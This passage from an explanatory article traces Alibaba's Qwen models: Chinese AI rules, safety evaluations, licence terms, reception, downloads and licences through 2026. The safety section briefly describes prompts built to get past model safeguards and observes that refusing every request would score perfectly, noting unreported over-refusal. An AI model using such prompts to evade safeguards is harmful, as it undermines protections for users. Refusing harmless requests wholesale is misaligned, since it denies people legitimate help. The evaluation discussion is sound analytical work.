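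Mistakes are also harder to correct when the weights are open. A company can fix or withdraw a faulty model that it runs as a chatbot, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Alibaba released Qwen-72B only two months after the report, and the argument from size is much harder to make for that model.

### China's rules and downloadable weights

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep out illegal content, take steps against discrimination, use lawful sources of training data, and give human annotators clear rules. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

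Alibaba published the Qwen-7B weights 12 days before the rules took effect, going by the date in TechNode's *Alibaba open sources two large models with 7 billion parameters* (2023). It opened its Tongyi Qianwen chatbot to the public four weeks after they took effect, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba opens Tongyi Qianwen AI model to the public to drive adoption* (2023), and released the Qwen-14B weights soon afterwards.

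The chatbot was clearly a public service, but it is less clear whether the rules also applied to publishing the weights. The rules exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, and they count API access as a service, but they do not mention downloadable models. A company that built a public chatbot in China on Qwen-14B would have had to comply regardless of Alibaba's own duties.

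The rules would not have made the report's missing details public in any case. A provider must explain its training data and annotation rules to regulators during an inspection, but it need not publish them. Alibaba may have given the authorities details about its chatbot that it left out of the report on Qwen-1.

In *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Leonard Lin found that Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model from a later generation, refused some political questions. Lin ran the model locally, so the refusals must have come from its training and not from a filter on Alibaba's servers. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) notes in his summary of the test that the answers varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. The model also refused far less often in Chinese than in English, which is surprising if the aim was to satisfy Chinese regulators. Testing its safety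 in only one language could therefore have been misleading.

### What Alibaba published later

Alibaba's next full report on its language models, the *Qwen2 Technical Report*, has a section on safety. It describes how the team wrote principles for models to follow and listed behaviour for them to avoid. The team then had language models write some answers that followed the principles and others that broke them, and trained on both. This explains the method much better than the single sentence in the 2023 report, but the team still did not publish the principles or the number of safety examples.

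The team also measured harmful answers. It collected prompts in several languages that were likely to get past a model's safeguards, and counted how often three models gave a harmful answer. These are the percentages from 2024:

| Topic | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
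| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |

Qwen2-72B-Instruct did much better on safety than Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. It led GPT-4 by at most one point on any topic, and the team did not give the number of prompts, so that lead may be due to chance. The team acknowledged the model had "much room" to improve, especially on pornography, where more than a fifth of its answers were harmful.

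The test would also give a perfect zero on all four topics to a model that refused every request. Interpreting the scores therefore requires knowing how often the models refuse harmless requests, which the team did not report. The team published safety results only for the largest model, so there are none for Qwen2-7B, which the team calls "widely utilized" because the model runs on modest hardware.

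In 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight models that classify prompts and answers as safe, controversial or unsafe. Developers can choose to run one alongside a chat model and block what it flags, a safeguard that people who downloaded Qwen models in 2023 did not have.

Alibaba now also has a public policy on misuse, an undated web page titled *Model Governance*. It prohibits using Qwen for purposes such as fraud, exploiting minors and promoting violence, and it tells users to have a qualified professional review any high-risk decision in medicine, law or finance. The page mentions a "Safety Evaluation Phase" in model development but gives no test results.

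Alibaba enforces the policy through automated checks, human reviewers and user reports, and it can issue warnings, remove content or suspend accounts. These measures suit a service that Alibaba runs, but they have little effect on someone who uses a downloaded copy, since Alibaba can't see the conversations and has no account to suspend. The problem remains because Alibaba still releases open weights, including those of Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison (2026) reviewed in August.

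Alibaba's *Business integrity* page also reports that Qwen models were among the first to receive enhanced-level certification under China's national standard for generative AI safety. That is more than Alibaba could cite in its 2023 report, and the company did not set the standard alone. But developers cannot learn from a certificate how often a particular model gives harmful answers or refuses harmless requests.

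## The licence, the reception and the releases that followed

Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023* (2023), dated 3 August, bound anyone who used Qwen-7B or Qwen-14B that year. Using or distributing any part of the models counted as acceptance.

### The 2023 licence, clause by clause

Clause 2 of the licence grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and distribute the models. Clause 3 lets developers publish modified versions on their own terms, provided they pass on the agreement, mark the files they changed and keep Alibaba's copyright notice.

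Clause 4, the main commercial limit, required companies to request a separate licence for commercial use if their product or service had more than 100 million monthly active users. Companies below that threshold could sell products built on Qwen without asking or paying.

Clause 5 requires users to obey the law, including export controls. It also bans them from using the models or their output to improve any other large language model. Qwen and models derived from it are exempt, so a developer could train Qwen-7B, but not Llama 2, on answers from Qwen-14B. Alibaba would have struggled to enforce this ban once users had downloaded the models.

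Under clause 6, developers own their modifications but get no general right to use Alibaba's trademarks. They also lose the licence if they sue anyone for infringement over the models or their output. A newspaper that sued Alibaba for training Qwen on its articles would therefore have had to stop using the models.

Under clause 7, Alibaba provides the models "as is" and accepts no responsibility for their "safety or stability" and no liability for damages. Users must also defend Alibaba against claims arising from their use. If a company's Qwen chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and the patient sued Alibaba, the company would have to cover Alibaba's costs. Software licences often disclaim warranties, but this one left developers responsible for models whose safety results Alibaba had not published.

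Clause 8 lets Alibaba end the licence if a user breaks its terms, after which the user must delete the models. Clause 9 applies Chinese law and sends all disputes to the courts of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city.

### How it compared with Llama 2's licence

The agreement imposes a general duty to obey the law but does not list prohibited harmful uses. Meta's July 2023 licence for Llama 2 came with an acceptable use policy that banned uses such as terrorism, child exploitation, weapons development and disinformation. The policy also required developers to tell users about known dangers of their systems.

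Meta's policy was also hard to enforce and probably stopped few determined criminals. But it gave Meta grounds to end a licence over conduct that may be legal, such as some disinformation. Alibaba, to end one, would have had to show that the user had broken a law or another term of the agreement.

Meta's licence for Llama 2 set a higher threshold of 700 million monthly users, as the technology news site Forkast notes. Meta counted users across all of a company's products and affiliates, but only when Llama 2 was released, so a start-up that grew later did not need permission. Alibaba's limit applied whenever a product passed 100 million. Both licences banned using the model to improve other language models, in almost the same words.

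### The research licence

A stricter agreement, Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen RESEARCH LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023), followed on 30 November. It allows use only for research or evaluation, and commercial users must request a licence whatever the size of their business.

The licence text doesn't name any models, but among the Qwen-1 models it covered only the 1.8B. Alibaba released Qwen-72B on the same day as the 1.8B and labelled it with the ordinary licence, as it had Qwen-7B. Companies could therefore sell products built on Qwen-72B, the strongest model, while the smallest and weakest had the tightest terms. Alibaba did not explain this choice.

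The non-commercial clause also caused confusion when it reappeared on the next generation's 1.8B model. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *License clarity, please*, computerdarren asked whether commercial use was allowed, because according to the project's GitHub page, developers did not need to submit a request for it.

### Why "open weights" is the better term

Alibaba and much of the press called the models open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, does not accept licences that discriminate against groups of users or fields of use. The 2023 licence does both, because it has a special rule for very large services and bans using Qwen to improve rival models. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, classes Alibaba Cloud's agreement as "Proprietary Free".

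Even with a more permissive licence, Qwen-1 would not have met the definition of open-source AI that the Open Source Initiative published in 2024. That definition also requires the training code and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Alibaba provided neither for Qwen-1, so people could run and modify the models but not reproduce them from scratch.

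### Was Alibaba first?

TechNode reported in August 2023 that Alibaba was the first Chinese tech giant to open its models. The Decoder, an AI news site, also called it the first "major Chinese tech company" to do so.

Other Chinese developers had published weights before Alibaba. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University released ChatGLM-6B in March. Baichuan released a 7B model in June and a 13B model in July, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released InternLM-7B in July. The laboratory developed InternLM with SenseTime, a large AI company, so whether The Decoder's version is accurate also depends on what counts as "major". *China's LLMs Open Up*, an August 2023 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Alibaba as following Baichuan and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

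The claim is defensible if it means that Alibaba was the first of China's biggest internet companies to release a model in the wave that followed ChatGPT. Alibaba's terms were also more generous than some earlier ones. Baichuan's 13B models, for example, were free for academic users, but every commercial user needed a licence.

### How the press and developers responded

All three articles were about the 7B release and focused on access and competition. Each mentioned the 100-million-user limit, but none gave a benchmark score or mentioned the ban on improving other models. TechNode expected the release to intensify global competition among open models. *China's LLMs Open Up* compared it to the March 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, which had set off a surge of work on models strongest in English, and suggested that good Chinese models could do the same in China. It added that a small model might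 be an advantage there because US export controls had made AI chips hard to get.

There is less evidence of what developers thought of the 14B model. Its Hugging Face page (Qwen, 2023) had 202 likes at one later count, which suggests some interest but doesn't show whether the model worked well for the people who tried it. Rival developers took it seriously enough to test it for contamination within a month.

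A later ranking in Epoch AI's *Qwen-14B* places the model 9th of the 26 that the research institute tracks from that time or earlier. It scores 102 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. LLaMA-65B, a model more than four times its size, has the same score.

That is a strong result for a 14B model, but Mistral 7B, released within days at half the size, matched it with a score of 103. Qwen-14B did better on MMLU and GSM8K, while Mistral 7B was slightly ahead on several tests of language and reasoning. Training on similar problems may have raised some of Qwen-14B's scores, including the one on GSM8K.

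Epoch tracks only a selection of models, so Qwen-14B's rank of ninth out of 26 doesn't mean it was ninth in the world. By 2026, Qwen-14B had fallen to 218th of 248, and the best model scored 173.

### From 1.5 million to 3 billion downloads

Around the release of Qwen-72B, *Alibaba Cloud Makes More LLMs Available to Support Open-Source Community*, an article on Alibaba's news site Alizila, reported over 1.5 million downloads of Qwen models since August 2023. The figure came from Alibaba Cloud and covered Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B, the image-reading Qwen-VL and their chat versions. It combined downloads from Hugging Face and Alibaba's own platform, ModelScope.

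In August 2026 Alibaba reported more than 3 billion downloads, about 2,000 times the earlier count. The new figure covers over 460 models, a much larger set than before, so the increase does not measure the growth of any one product.

The press also disagreed about the period the 3 billion downloads covered. Rai (2026) wrote in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that they had taken place in the past six months. A Chinese news item published by TMTPost the day before, *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次*, gave 3 billion as the total to date. TMTPost's reading seems more likely, since the accompanying figure of 460 models was also a running total.

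Rai compared Alibaba's figure of 3 billion with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. If the 3 billion goes back to 2023 and includes ModelScope, the comparison greatly exaggerates Alibaba's lead. Hugging Face's report still describes Qwen as part of the "default workflow" for developers choosing a model to adapt, which is better evidence of its popularity than the comparison.

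Hugging Face counts downloads by requests for certain files, so the total doesn't measure how many people use a model. A server that fetches the model every time it restarts can add hundreds of downloads, while thousands of people who use it through one company's website may add only one.

Downloads are also a poor measure of which models are the most capable. At one point the Hugging Face page for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, then Alibaba's largest open-weight model, listed 978 downloads in the previous month. Few organisations have the hardware to run a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

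### Towards Apache 2.0

Alibaba kept using the August 2023 licence for some of its larger models in 2024, including Qwen1.5-110B and Qwen2-72B-Instruct. The smaller Qwen2 models moved to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, as the developer cstr pointed out in another Hugging Face discussion, *license*. In September 2024, Alibaba Cloud wrote a successor to the 2023 agreement for Qwen2.5-72B, the *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which kept the 100-million-user limit.

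Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, according to a copyright notice from OpenDatalab (2025), a Shanghai group that built on the model. Apache 2.0 has no user limit, does not ban improving other models and does not specify a court. A developer could therefore legally use Qwen3's answers to train a competing model, which the 2023 licence had forbidden for Qwen-1.

Alibaba did not apply these terms to its best models, however. In January 2025 it started a stronger line, Max, and sold access to it without releasing the weights. Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max were also closed, while smaller models such as Qwen3.6-27B remained free to download. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, another DeepLearning.AI article, interprets keeping the top models closed as an attempt to earn revenue from them, and notes that the move followed changes in the Qwen team's leadership.

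### The 2026 licences

Alibaba partly reversed course in August 2026, when it released the weights of a Max model for the first time. Open Source For You had reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of revenue from large commercial users, on terms similar to those the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had set for its Kimi K3 model. Alibaba then published the largest model under a custom licence and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0.

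*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes two commercial conditions in the custom licence. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Companies that sell access to the model or build coding assistants on it need a separate licence if their revenue exceeds $50 million a year. According to the technology news site eWeek (2026), the second condition does not apply to internal use. The downloadable version handles only text, whereas Alibaba's paid service accepts images and video.

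Later that month, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter preview of the Qwen4 design. Its licence, the Qwen Community License 1.0, has a similar crediting rule. The second condition has no revenue minimum, so any company that offers model access or an "AI Work Assistant" must get permission before using the model commercially.

| Licence | Product with over 100 million monthly users | Business that sells access to the model |
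|---|---|---|
| Tongyi Qianwen (2023) | Needs a separate licence | No special rule |
| Apache 2.0 | No special rule | No special rule |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | Must credit the model | Needs a separate licence above $50 million in annual revenue |
| Qwen Community 1.0 (2026) | Must credit the model | Needs a separate licence at any size |

The 100 million threshold remains from 2023, but crossing it now brings a much lighter duty. A shopping app with 200 million users would have needed Alibaba's permission to use Qwen-14B, but it can use Flash-Next if it displays the model's name. However, a three-person start-up that sells access to models could host Qwen-14B without permission and now needs permission to host Flash-Next.

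The Community License also requires a company to get permission for every commercial use of Flash-Next if it or any affiliate sells model access or a work assistant. This covers uses unrelated to those products, and only internal use is exempt.

Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) argues that Alibaba designed the Max licence to protect its own platform. The wording of the Community License supports a similar reading, since its two examples of work assistants, Qoder and QwenWork, are both Alibaba products. But neither licence is stricter than the 2023 agreement in every respect. For example, the Community License does not ban improving other models.

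Some developers still saw the new terms as a step back from Apache 2.0. One started a discussion on the Flash-Next page asking, "Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?" Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, notes that the licence may also not qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act, which relieves developers of some documentation duties.

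Alibaba again withheld the weights of its flagship model when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but of the earlier Max models, only Qwen3.8-Max had open weights. TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported at the launch that Alibaba would release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models later.

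One of these, Qwen4-35B-A3B, is now available under Apache 2.0, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (4 December 2026). The model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. Developers can run it on their own machines, and companies of any size can sell access to it or products built on it.
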